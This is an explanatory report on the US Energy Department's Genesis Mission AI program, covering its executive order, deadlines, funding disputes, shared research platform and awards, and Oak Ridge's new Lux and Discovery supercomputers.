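# Oak Ridge's supercomputers and the Genesis Mission: the US Energy Department's AI program since 2025

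## What the executive order of November 2025 requires

The Genesis Mission is a US government program to speed up scientific research with artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump launched it by executive order on November 24, 2025, and gave most of the work to the Department of Energy (DOE). An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can direct how they use the powers and money they already have, but only Congress can give them new powers or more money.

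Besides its work on energy policy, DOE pays for much of the country's research in the physical sciences, maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile and oversees 17 national laboratories, which run supercomputers and other instruments too large for most universities. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and a former director of IBM Research, described the program to a House committee two weeks after the launch. In *Testimony of the Honorable Dr. Darío Gil*, Gil (2025) put the number of the department's scientists and engineers at 40,000.

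Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL), in Tennessee, is one of the 17 national laboratories. The contractor UT-Battelle manages it for DOE. The laboratory's largest computers belong to its Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which grants time on them to outside researchers. The laboratory occupies only part of the Oak Ridge Reservation, federal land that the government acquired in 1942 for the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. A company that leases reservation land from DOE may therefore have no connection to the laboratory or its computers.

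Frontier has been OLCF's main machine since 2022. It was the first computer to pass one exaflop (a billion billion calculations a second) at full scientific precision. Gil told the committee that DOE operated the world's three most powerful publicly benchmarked supercomputers: Frontier, Aurora in Illinois and El Capitan in California.

The Mission had forerunners. Trump signed an earlier AI order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", on January 23, 2025. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes that order's purpose as reversing the Biden administration's AI policies. America's AI Action Plan followed in July, with a list of nearly a hundred federal actions. It included a pledge to create the world's largest and best scientific datasets for AI, as Hendrix (2025) recalled in *Trump Executive Order Launches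 AI ‘Genesis Mission’*. Hendrix also noted that the Mission resembles FASST, a 2024 DOE initiative under President Biden that likewise promised to coordinate the laboratories' supercomputers and combine their data. In *Genesis Mission Seeks to Bolster Scientific Discovery, National Security, Energy Dominance*, written for the law firm Holland & Knight, Crossan and Franco (2025) trace the basic idea to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, but they infer this from the similarity of the proposals, since the order doesn't mention the commission.

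### The label "Super Intelligence"

DOE pages from late 2026 use "SI" where earlier versions used "AI" because Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on September 29, 2026, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" on their websites and in reports, letters and other non-statutory documents. The law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explained that the new term covers the technologies that federal law already defines as AI, so the scope of the law stays the same.

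The Department of Energy's *What is Super Intelligence?* defines SI just as broadly, as a technology area that includes "machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations, or decisions", which would include a spam filter. AI developers use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) noted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. DOE still uses both terms. Giella found that half of the 12 projects in one Genesis announcement, which promised to advance "Super Intelligence for science", had "AI" in their listings.

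### Leadership and the Platform

Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), has seven sections. The first states the purpose, and the second divides the leadership between two people. The Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, implements the Mission within DOE and may name a senior political appointee to run it day to day; he chose Gil. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has "general leadership", which means he coordinates the other agencies and issues guidance to them. *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* (Nuclear News, 2025) observed that this leaves political appointees to decide on both the platform and the research goals. According to the newsletter Nimitz Tech (2025), a congressman at the December hearing asked which one person was accountable for the whole Mission, and Gil answered that he was.

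Section 3 holds the main task. DOE must establish and operate the American Science and Security Platform, a joined system with six components:

1. computing power, from the laboratories' supercomputers and from secure cloud services, for training and running AI models and for simulation;
2. AI frameworks, including agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) to explore possible designs, assess experimental results and automate research steps;
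3. computational tools for prediction, simulation and the optimization of designs;
4. foundation models, meaning large AI models that serve many uses, for particular scientific fields;
5. secure access to datasets, whether federal, open or proprietary, along with synthetic data from DOE's computers;
6. tools for experiments and manufacturing that run by themselves or with AI assistance.

The components are meant to form a loop. Scientists train a model on existing data, the model proposes an experiment, a robotic laboratory performs it, and the result is added to the data for the next round. *The Genesis Mission*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies analysis by Navin Girishankar and Chris Borges, illustrates the possible gain with a robot in one materials laboratory that ran 688 experiments in eight days, more than a typical doctoral student would run in four years. Faster experiments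 speed up only part of research, however. DOE also has to provide the six components only "to the maximum extent practicable".

Section 4 requires DOE to list at least 20 "science and technology challenges of national importance", spanning nuclear energy (fission and fusion), biotechnology, quantum information science, critical materials, advanced manufacturing, and semiconductors and other microelectronics. DOE may add other domains, because the order introduces these six with the word "including". The White House fact sheet lists space exploration instead of advanced manufacturing. The Mission's best-known goal, to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, comes from a DOE press release of the same day, *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), rather than from the order. The order contains only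 a promise to "multiply the return on taxpayer investment", with no figure or date.

Section 5 covers DOE's work with outside collaborators. Kratsios is to convene the other agencies, find data they can contribute and arrange fellowships and prize competitions. For companies and universities, the Energy Secretary must write standard agreements for joint research and for sharing data and models. He must also set policies on who owns, licenses and sells intellectual property, including inventions from AI-directed experiments. He must set uniform rules on data access and cybersecurity for every outside collaborator, and procedures to ensure "the highest standards of vetting" for anyone who wants to use the Platform. The order sets no deadlines for these duties. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* therefore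 advised companies to watch for later DOE guidance, which would settle eligibility and terms.

### The deadlines

The dated tasks are in sections 3, 4 and 6. Counted from the day of signature, they fall as follows.

| Due | Time allowed | Task |
|---|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 | 60 days | List of at least 20 challenges, from DOE to the science adviser |
| February 22, 2026 | 90 days | Inventory of computing, storage and networking resources, including those of industry partners |
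| March 24, 2026 | 120 days | First set of data and model assets, and a plan for adding data from other agencies, universities and companies |
| July 22, 2026 | 240 days | Review of robotic laboratories and production facilities |
| August 21, 2026 | 270 days | Initial operating capability of the Platform for at least one challenge |
| November 24, 2026 | 1 year | First annual report to the president |

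Within 30 days of receiving the list, Kratsios must review it and coordinate an expanded version with the other agencies. DOE then updates the expanded list every year.

Four of the six entries are lists, plans or reviews. Only the August entry calls for something that works, and it merely requires the Secretary to "seek to demonstrate" it. Girishankar and Borges of CSIS called the timelines aggressive, because people who can build scientific foundation models are scarce in government and earn far more in industry. In *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) interpreted the August task as a demonstration with existing tools and legal powers. Their reading fits the wording better. A modest demonstration on one problem would satisfy the order, but would be little evidence of whether the full Platform can work.

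The annual report must cover the Platform's status, the integration of the laboratories, users, scientific results and partnerships. It goes to the president through Kratsios and the White House budget office. The order does not require DOE to publish it or send it to Congress.

### What the order leaves out

The order provides no money. The phrase "subject to available appropriations" occurs six times, including in the provisions on the August demonstration, the expanded list of challenges and other agencies' use of the Platform, and section 7 applies a similar condition to the whole order. Gil answered at the hearing that Congress had already supplied funds to start the Mission in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 budget law. Sokhansanj and Arnold identify the likely provision as $150 million through September 2026 for "transformational artificial intelligence models", though the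 order does not mention it. Beyond that, CSIS read the order as requiring DOE to redeploy existing resources. Giving computer time to the Mission leaves less for other researchers, and Girishankar and Borges thought such trade-offs would decide whether scientists welcomed the program or resisted it. House Democrats added that the administration was cutting research budgets while making these promises.

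The order refers to "DOE national laboratories" as a group and does not name any individual laboratory, so any role Oak Ridge has in the Mission comes from DOE's own decisions.

The third omission is any requirement that DOE test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen more harmful, before scientists use them. Section 3 requires compliance with rules on classification, supply chains and cybersecurity, and section 5 adds the vetting of users, but these provisions only control access and guard against leaks. Sokhansanj and Arnold thought the timing awkward, since biotechnology is a priority domain and several biosafety rules that Trump had ordered in May 2025 were still unfinished that December. They also saw an opportunity, because the Mission gave the government a reason to finish the rules.

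The administration has partial answers. Gil told the committee that laboratory experiments would check the models' predictions, that experts would choose the training data, and that a risk-management framework would determine which research stayed open and which DOE restricted. The first two measures make results more reliable but don't make misuse harder. DOE addresses misuse more directly in work it describes outside the order. It is developing adversarial tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw out harmful behavior from models, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and for cyberattacks on the power grid. Trump also signed a separate order on AI security, Executive Order 14409, on June 2, 2026, which the Congressional Research Service explained in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order asks developers for a month's access to advanced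 models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Neither step adds a testing requirement to the Genesis order.

### Arguments over the design

Trump's order calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", and critics have disputed the comparison on several grounds. In *Likening Trump’s AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, an opinion piece in the South China Morning Post, Zhang argued that the government seized the land, hired the scientists and controlled the patents in the 1940s, but is now a "mere tenant" of the technology companies. Part of this argument rests on a misreading. Zhang reads the order as telling the Secretary to obtain access to proprietary data, but "secure" is an adjective there, because the order requires the Platform to offer "secure access"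 to datasets of many kinds. Zhang also shortens the clause about computing resources from industry partners, which in full begins with federal resources, including DOE's own machines. The point about patents is stronger, because the order leaves ownership to policies that DOE had yet to write.

The commentary site CAFE objected that a program for discovery should be modeled on a scientific effort, such as Apollo or the Human Genome Project, and not on a race to build a weapon. Officials have used both comparisons. Gil used the phrase "Manhattan or Apollo-scale" when addressing Congress, and McKenzie (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* that Kratsios called the Mission the largest marshaling of federal science since Apollo. CSIS saw a practical problem with both precedents. Those projects took years and built new institutions, and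 the Manhattan Project had a wartime urgency that overcame resistance, while Genesis must reform old institutions without emergency powers.

The plan to pool data drew specific doubts. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2025) described the aim as concentrating the nation's scientific data in one place. Girishankar and Borges argued, in effect, that DOE cannot do this on its own authority. The laboratories run on different networks, universities keep the results of their own researchers, and international projects have foreign partners, so each transfer needs agreements that a president cannot impose by order. They also warned that a model trained on sensitive data could reveal it. House Democrats pressed Gil on the same risk. According to the trade outlet MeriTalk, he replied that DOE would treat models as it treats the data they were trained on. He said DOE might share a model trained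 on public data but would not give private companies one trained on classified information, and that using separate models for separate fields would limit the mixing of secrets.

That rule is sensible, but it is in tension with what Gil and the Stanford physicist Kathryn Moler wrote the day after the launch. They argued that scientists must use AI to produce verifiable results, with data, methods and code open to public scrutiny, as McKenzie reported. Outsiders cannot check the work in that way when the data are secret or belong to a company, and the order has no procedure for choosing between protecting the data and allowing that scrutiny.

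Supporters start from the White House's argument that scientific progress has stalled despite rising budgets, with more researchers needed for the same output. CSIS agreed that progress has stalled, though it noted that nobody is sure why, and judged the Mission well timed because scientists were already adopting AI tools. Sokhansanj and Arnold thought DOE was a good choice to lead because of its laboratories, computers and experience with large facilities. In a friendly critique in 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, urged DOE to be selective about which parts of the Platform it builds, and Congress to demand concrete goals before giving its support.

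Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the House science committee, told the hearing that private partners were essential to energy, economic and national security (Babin, 2025). Gil's case for them was that companies carry out nearly 70% of the country's trillion dollars of research and development. Nimitz Tech reported that he described arrangements in which a company helps to build computing capacity at a laboratory and shares its use. Two Democrats, Bill Foster and April McClain Delaney, wanted an assurance that the partners would not be a select few firms, and Gil agreed. The order does not bind him to that, because it requires DOE to vet its partners and offer them standard agreements, but not to choose them by open competition.

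## The shared platform, its projects and the dispute over money

DOE's laboratories keep their own computers and data, and a layer of shared software gives researchers one login, one data catalog and one set of commands for all the machines. DOE's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026), a set of slides from March, divides the civilian work on this layer between two groups of laboratory staff. The American Science Cloud provides the infrastructure, and the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon) provides reusable parts for scientific AI, such as tools for preparing data, evaluating models and running agents. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), DOE's nuclear weapons branch, funds its own teams.

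ORNL calls the American Science Cloud (AmSC) the cornerstone of the Mission, and ORNL staff run much of the platform. *AmSC November Webinar Slides* lists ORNL staff as the heads of operations and of interfaces and services, an area that includes data services. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, leads the AI services, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, in California, leads the integration of partners. Argonne also received the money for ModCon. By March 2026, ten science teams had started work that the shared tools are meant to support, on subjects such as fusion, the power grid, quantum magnets and automated biology.

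The shared parts have cost little so far. In December 2025 DOE announced $320 million in AI awards. Clare Zhang's *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (2025), written for the American Institute of Physics, reported that $40 million of this went to four laboratories for the American Science Cloud and $30 million to Argonne for ModCon. Part of the money came from the $150 million in the budget law of July 2025, which Congress meant mainly for cleaning and preparing scientific data for AI. The law gave NNSA another $115 million. It also requires DOE to start work on self-improving AI models for science and to offer them to researchers through cloud computing. *Designing FAIR Workflows at OLCF* (2025), an ORNL paper, connects the American Science Cloud to that clause, which became law four months before Trump signed the Genesis order.

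### One research job, step by step

A university team with a Genesis award first needs an account on American Science Cloud. The team's leader fills in a questionnaire about the resources the project needs, waits for approval and registers the project, and the other members then ask to join. According to American Science Cloud's *Getting Started*, staff of Argonne, Berkeley, Oak Ridge and the SLAC accelerator laboratory can use their normal credentials, while most university researchers need a new account. ORNL worked on the single sign-on, which the laboratory's computing chief, Gina Tourassi, described as an administrative problem as well as a technical one. The login works, but few people can use it. In May 2026 only DOE laboratories had access, according to *Intro to AmSC for HEP* (Childers, 2026). By September, access was limited to approved teams with a small first-stage award, according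 to American Science Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Next the team searches a catalog that lists datasets, where they are and how to get access to them. In trials in July 2026, staff uploaded 95 data files, and the software worked out their structure and built 90 searchable tables. The whole process took under two hours, according to the Department of Energy's *ModCon Confab26* (2026). The catalog works, but its usefulness depends on the data that laboratories have prepared for it. Gil said that making existing datasets ready for AI still required "a huge amount of effort", Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

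The team can then put questions to an AI model through the Model Access Gateway, which seems to be the most finished part of the system. Users choose a commercial model and create a key, without negotiating a contract with each vendor. They can also store their own models in a shared registry. A separate inference engine (software that runs trained models for users) still had only an empty entry marked "TBD" on the American Science Cloud's *AmSC Inference Engine* page in July. Testers, at least, can also train new models. In one of the July trials, an AI agent set up the software on Polaris, an Argonne supercomputer, fixed six errors and completed a training run in 55 minutes.

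For simulations, a common interface accepts jobs for the supercomputers at Oak Ridge, Argonne and NERSC, the computing center at Berkeley. Using instructions in ordinary language, one trial team went from nothing to running materials calculations at NERSC in about two hours. This also works for early users. The battery team might have to apply for supercomputer time separately. In July, DOE promised award winners high-performance computing, but the cloud's instructions for first-stage projects mention only the Model Access Gateway.

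The last step is for a robotic laboratory to make the material and return the measurements. This is still only planned as a general service, but individual projects have made their own connections of this kind. Gil told Congress in December 2025 that DOE had already built some workflows in which supercomputers conduct experiments and act on the results, and ORNL researchers have tested AI agents in 3D printing. In October 2026 DOE put $30 million over three years into four laboratory robotics testbeds, which are meant to develop tools that other laboratories can reuse.

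### A plant experiment at Oak Ridge

*Exploring the Genesis Platform Capabilities to Accelerate Scientific Discovery in OPAL* (Rosendo, Souza and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of what the platform can do in one ORNL project. The team connected the laboratory's automated greenhouse to Frontier and the American Science Cloud for OPAL, a biology project that ORNL shares with Argonne, Berkeley and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. A conveyor in the greenhouse carries plants past cameras day and night, which produces hundreds of gigabytes of data a day. Analysis was the slow part, because in a typical 40-day experiment a scientist spent about 12 hours turning images into measurements such as leaf area and had the results only after the experiment was over.

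The new system does most of its processing before anyone asks a question. Every hour it sends new images to Frontier, where an AI model marks the parts that show the plant. Other software calculates each plant's traits and publishes them to a shared data store. A biologist can then type a question in ordinary language. An AI agent on the American Science Cloud writes and runs code to answer it from the stored data, then returns both the answer and the code. If the measurements don't exist yet, the agent proposes a plan, and Frontier processes the images needed once the biologist agrees.

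The team used the system in a 40-day trial of 360 pennycress plants exposed to different amounts of nickel. The system answered questions about stored data in 3 to 10 seconds. Processing new images for eight plants took about five minutes, or between 30 minutes and two hours when Frontier's queue was busy. On May 3, 2026, the agent found that five plants had lost more than 30% of their leaf area and suggested a watering fault. Technicians watered them, and four had recovered by the next morning. Under the old method, nobody would have seen the drop in the data until the trial ended.

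Rosendo and colleagues estimate that the system extracts about 100 times more traits and cuts analysis time by a factor of about 600. The second figure compares 12 hours of a scientist's work with little more than a minute of waiting, so it excludes the effort of building the system and the background computing on Frontier. They report no test of accuracy, and one of their sample answers suggests that one is needed. The agent described a nickel-treated plant as "well above the control plants", although two untreated plants in the same table were less than 3% smaller. The participating biologists forecast that the system will at least double their productivity in experiments where analysis is the bottleneck.

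The study is also a limited test of a *shared* platform. The greenhouse and Frontier both belong to ORNL, so the job never moved between different laboratories' computers. Rosendo and colleagues leave that for future work. The data store was not ready for other projects. The team relied on software from outside the platform to move the images, pass messages between the systems and place the agent on Frontier. They defend using outside software, reasonably enough, because good tools for those tasks already exist and each facility has its own security rules.

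### Delivery against the deadlines

DOE published a list of 26 challenges on February 12, 2026, as Clare Zhang (2026) reported in *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*. The January 23 deadline was for submitting the list, so its publication three weeks later doesn't prove that DOE was late. On July 22, Kratsios announced a wider set of challenges that draws on other agencies, including a search for the root causes of chronic disease with data from health and environmental agencies.

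There is little public evidence either way on the inventory of computers, the data plan or the review of robotic laboratories. The March slides partly overlap with the inventory, as they list 17 infrastructure partners and give a timeline for DOE's supercomputers.

DOE demonstrated a version of the Platform at a summit in Washington on July 22, a month before the August deadline. The demonstration was a recorded video, which disappointed some of the audience, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). The plant study is better evidence, because biologists used parts of the platform in a real experiment that spring, and automated laboratories are one of the 26 challenges. The demonstration and the study together probably satisfy the order's mild wording, but they don't amount to a finished national platform. In September, DOE still wrote on its main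 Genesis page that the Mission "is building" one.

The first annual report was due on November 24. DOE does not have to make it public, so the lack of a published copy would not prove that DOE missed the deadline.

Work with outside partners had no deadline, but it grew quickly. At least 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed agreements with DOE. The department also set up the Genesis Mission Consortium, through which members find partners and contribute computing power, AI tools and expertise. Gil told Wilkinson in November that the consortium had around 70 members, up from about 40 in July. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) gave a figure of more than 340, but its breakdown is identical to DOE's count of the institutions that share in its research awards. The article seems to have mistaken that count for the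 consortium's membership.

### The research awards

DOE invited proposals in March 2026 and received over 5,000, a record for the department, as Gil said in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). It selected 278 on July 22. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) gives the split:

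| Type of institution | Projects led | Institutions taking part |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 168 | 142 |
| DOE and NNSA laboratories | 87 | 16 |
| Companies | 19 | 157 |
| Nonprofits | 4 | 13 |
| Other | 0 | 14 |

Companies are the largest group of participants but lead only 7% of the projects. On October 8, DOE added 12 large awards and six small ones. Its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) put the first-year total at 297, but the awards in the two announcements add up to 296.

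Most of the July awards are Phase I projects, which receive $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months. Each small team has to demonstrate a research procedure that uses AI and measure whether the AI gives an advantage. After six months DOE decides whether the team is eligible for Phase II, which offers larger teams $6 million to $15 million over three years. The March slides gave Phase I teams until December 17, 2026 to submit their Phase II proposals, less than five months after DOE selected them and before the six-month decision, though DOE said the date might change. Experienced teams could apply for Phase II directly. The largest project, on nuclear energy, is to receive $60 million, four times the advertised maximum of $15 million.

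The reported awards are hard to reconcile with the $293 million DOE offered. FedScoop reported in July that DOE had allocated $250 million of that money, and the 12 large awards in October were worth another $159 million, for a total of $409 million. Part of the difference may be money for the later years of three-year projects, which would depend on future budgets.

The "$5 billion" in press coverage is the total that federal agencies have committed to the Mission, as Kratsios announced at the July summit, not the value of these awards. About 15 agencies had joined by November. Since the executive order could not create new money, the commitments must come from budgets that the agencies already have or hope to get. Companies have promised a further $2.5 billion, largely in computing, access to models and other services. Microsoft's share, for example, is $60 million, with $40 million in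 cloud and AI credits over three years and $20 million in engineering and other support. Such pledges are useful, but credits valued at a vendor's own prices are worth less to a laboratory than the same amount in cash.

### The dispute over money

By late 2026 there were reports that Gil's office was diverting research funds to Genesis. Gil disputed these reports in an interview with the American Institute of Physics, which Clare Zhang (2026) published on November 20 as *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

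Public figures show that most of the money was not new. DOE announced $320 million in awards in December 2025 and offered $293 million more in March, a total of $613 million. The 2025 law provided $265 million, including NNSA's part, so even if all of it had gone into these awards, $348 million would have had to come from elsewhere. IFP traced most of the funding to DOE's regular budget, including efforts that its Office of Science already supported, and to money that laboratories set aside for research they choose themselves. Clare Zhang had noted in December that DOE opened some of the competitions in 2024, before the Mission existed.

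DOE probably funded some Genesis awards by moving money out of other research, which left other scientists with less. It probably also gave the Genesis name to some work it was funding anyway, which took nothing from other scientists but makes the Mission look larger than it is. The totals don't separate the two kinds of award, so they can't settle the argument between Gil and his critics.

The wider budget added to the suspicion. Deborah Ross, the senior Democrat on the House science committee's energy panel, welcomed the Mission at the December 2025 hearing. But she pointed out that the administration had proposed cutting the Office of Science's budget by 7% in fiscal 2026 and had terminated billions of dollars in grants.

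For fiscal 2027 the White House requested $1.2 billion for a new DOE office for AI and quantum computing, which would support Genesis. Both chambers of Congress rejected the request, Wilkinson reported on November 23. A Senate committee's draft instead recommends letting three DOE offices spend up to about $467.8 million in total on Genesis work. This would fund the Mission but limit how much money the offices could shift to it from other research. For now, DOE is operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on December 11.

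Gil argues that Congress should give the Mission more money. He told Wilkinson that it was "limited by funding", and in June he told Axios that it also needed a bipartisan law to make it last. IFP wanted clearer aims before any new money. It objected that the Manhattan Project had one goal while Genesis has 26, and that the 21 topics in the call for proposals only partly match those goals. It also thought DOE should decide whether the challenges or the general platform came first, because doing both would be hard without more resources.

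### Doubling productivity in ten years

The Mission's best-known goal is to double scientific productivity in a decade, which requires growth of about 7% a year. Progress toward it is hard to measure. Productivity is output divided by input, and while input is easy to count in dollars or researchers, there is no agreed unit for output. Papers are a poor unit because AI makes them easier to write, and their number could double without any gain in knowledge.

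Gil applies the goal of doubling R&D productivity to the country's whole "trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine", according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). Companies do most of that research and are adopting AI independently, so even if productivity doubled, it would also be unclear how much of the gain was due to Genesis.

Gil offered Congress several measures of success in December 2025: AI computing capacity, the size and readiness of datasets, the models' ability to solve problems, and whether scientists adopt them. All of these could improve a great deal without any increase in scientific output. In October 2026 DOE announced an initiative in metascience, the study of how research works, to advance the goal of doubling research productivity. The department's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American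 Science* (2026) describes the initiative in a single line and gives no measure or baseline, and without a baseline nobody will be able to tell whether productivity has doubled.

Some of the 26 challenges have targets that are easier to test. The nuclear energy challenge aims to deliver reactors twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half, and the power grid challenge aims for decisions 20 to 100 times faster. Phase I teams must also report, in numbers, whether AI improved their work. Their first reviews should come in early 2027. If DOE publishes the results, including those of teams that found no advantage, outsiders could compare gains across more than 200 projects instead of relying on a few chosen examples.

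## Lux and Discovery, the new supercomputers at Oak Ridge

On October 27, 2025, four weeks before Trump signed the Genesis order, DOE announced two new supercomputers for ORNL. Lux is an AI machine that the department wanted quickly, and Discovery is the planned successor to Frontier. AMD (2025), which designs the main chips for both, described the pair as a $1 billion investment of private and public money. The announcements did not break down that sum by machine or by public and private share.

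AMD supplies both machines' CPUs (general-purpose processors) and GPUs (chips that run many calculations at once and do most of the AI computing), and also supplies networking hardware for Lux. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) builds both machines. OLCF announced that AMD would lead the Lux project and HPE would lead Discovery.

The two deals have different terms. In Reuters' *Exclusive-US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership* (2025), a DOE official said that the department would host the computers, the companies would provide the machines and capital, and both sides would share the computing power. This description fits only Lux, and not exactly, because DOE is also investing in Lux alongside AMD. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) puts Discovery under the "traditional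 procurement model", in which the government picks a supplier by competition and buys the machine.

Oracle's role in Lux is unclear. AMD named the company as a co-developer, and OLCF expected the machine to use Oracle's cloud, but DOE's own announcement didn't mention Oracle. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who keeps notes on large machines, observed that references to Oracle disappeared around early 2026.

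### A year from announcement to benchmark

DOE and AMD promised Lux for early 2026. Reuters reported a plan to have it online within six months, or by late April. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, called it the fastest deployment of a computer this size that she had seen. But by mid-2026, AMD said Lux was still under construction and expected funded projects to start on it in October. StorageNewsletter's *AMD AAI 2026* (2026) gave the same account on July 28.

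Lux entered the Top500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, on November 16. Four days later, Amir (2026) reported in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* that Lux was live. There is no clear public evidence on whether any funded project began in October.

Lux was therefore more than six months late by the plan that Reuters reported, but it took less than 13 months from announcement to ranking. DOE had argued that the new model would cut the time needed for a supercomputer "from years to months", and Discovery, announced the same day, won't arrive until 2028. Comparing the two somewhat overstates the time the model saves, because Lux uses a GPU that AMD was already selling, while Discovery needs processors that AMD had not yet released.

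### Why one machine has several speeds

A computer stores a number such as 0.1 in a fixed number of bits, which limits its precision. The FP64 format uses 64 bits and keeps about 16 significant digits. FP8, with eight bits, can represent at most 256 values, and FP4, with four bits, can represent only 16.

Simulations usually need FP64. A model of the weather or of a fusion plasma works in small time steps, each starting from the results of the last, so rounding errors can build up until they spoil the answer. In insideHPC's *TOP500 at SC24* (2024), the analyst Addison Snell called high-precision computing "still paramount" for science. Neural networks tolerate much less precise numbers, because each output depends on sums over many learned values, and small errors in those values tend to cancel. Shorter numbers need less memory and simpler circuits, so a chip can process more of them each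 second.

Lux has more than 4,000 AMD MI355X GPUs in more than 500 nodes. OLCF lists each GPU's top speed as 78 teraflops (trillion calculations a second) at FP64 and 5 petaflops (thousand trillion) at FP8, about 64 times as fast. The whole machine has a theoretical peak of 317 petaflops for simulation at FP64, 20 exaflops (million trillion) for training AI models at FP8, and 40 exaflops for running trained models at FP4.

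Real programs run below the peak because processors spend time waiting for data. In the Top500 test, which uses FP64, Lux reached 220.79 petaflops, or about 70% of its peak. China's LineShine, the fastest machine on the list, reached about 80% of its peak.

Speeds measured at different precisions are not comparable. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) put the combined score of all 500 machines on the November TOP500 list at 19.57 exaflops. Lux's FP8 figure is slightly higher than this total, but Lux accounts for only about 1% of it.

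### Training on Frontier's output

Frontier and Lux can share a file system named Orion, which holds over 600 petabytes. A fusion team could run thousands of plasma simulations on Frontier at FP64 and save the results to Orion. Lux's nodes would then copy the parts they need to their own fast drives (24 terabytes per node) and train an AI model on them at lower precision. The model would approximate the simulation in a fraction of the time, so the team could use it to search through many reactor designs and then check the best ones on Frontier.

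The shared storage saves the team from copying the data between computing centers. Moving one petabyte over a link of 100 gigabits a second takes about 22 hours even at full speed. To use this arrangement, the team needs an allocation of time on each machine.

Lux also has two systems for dividing up its nodes. Slurm, the usual software on supercomputers, puts jobs in a queue and runs each one until it finishes. Kubernetes, which comes from commercial cloud computing, keeps services running continuously, such as an AI model that answers questions at any hour. OLCF will shift nodes between the two as demand changes. Kubernetes could help projects like ORNL's greenhouse experiment, which sometimes had to wait in Frontier's queue.

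### Who gets the time

OLCF offers 3.5 million node-hours on Lux each year, equivalent to about 400 nodes running nonstop. Lux has over 500 nodes, and the rest of their capacity probably covers maintenance, gaps between jobs and the nodes that OLCF sets aside for permanent services. Half of the 3.5 million node-hours go to the Genesis Mission and the other half to paying partners and AMD, which will use its share to test and develop its products.

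| Share of Lux | Node-hours a year | Nodes in continuous use | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All time on offer | 3.5 million | about 400 | 3,200 |
| Genesis Mission | 1.75 million | about 200 | 1,600 |
| Paid use and AMD's own work | 1.75 million | about 200 | 1,600 |
| Smallest purchase, if renewed for a full year | 350,000 | about 40 | 320 |

The Genesis half is modest for a national program. If DOE divided it equally among the 296 awards announced by October 2026, each project would get about 5,900 node-hours a year, enough to run 64 nodes (512 GPUs) for just under four days. Some teams could receive far more, because many projects won't need Lux and DOE has other computers. But a team training a large model from scratch would still use a substantial part of the Mission's share.

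Paying customers must buy at least 175,000 node-hours for each six-month period. They can use, for example, 40 nodes for the whole period or 400 nodes for 18 days. Projects can start in any month and last up to five years. The paid half of the machine's time is 875,000 node-hours every six months, enough for five customers buying the minimum, or fewer after AMD takes its own share. Small companies will find the minimum hard to meet, as it equals 1.4 million GPU-hours. OLCF charges DOE's standard rate for user facilities but does not list the price with its terms for Lux.

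Security rules also limit who can use Lux. It has the same level of protection as Frontier, which permits work with export-controlled data. OLCF plans to add the stricter controls required for protected health records and data covered by US arms-export rules. Until then, projects that depend on identifiable patient records will have to run elsewhere, which could affect the Mission's work on chronic disease.

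### The case for sharing a machine with AMD

DOE's main argument for co-investment is speed. Wright said in GovCIO's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* that the government won't design or build the largest new machines itself, so it has to cooperate with industry quickly and flexibly. ORNL's director, Stephen Streiffer, said in the lab's announcement that the laboratories contribute curated data, experience in applying AI to science and a record of installing large systems.

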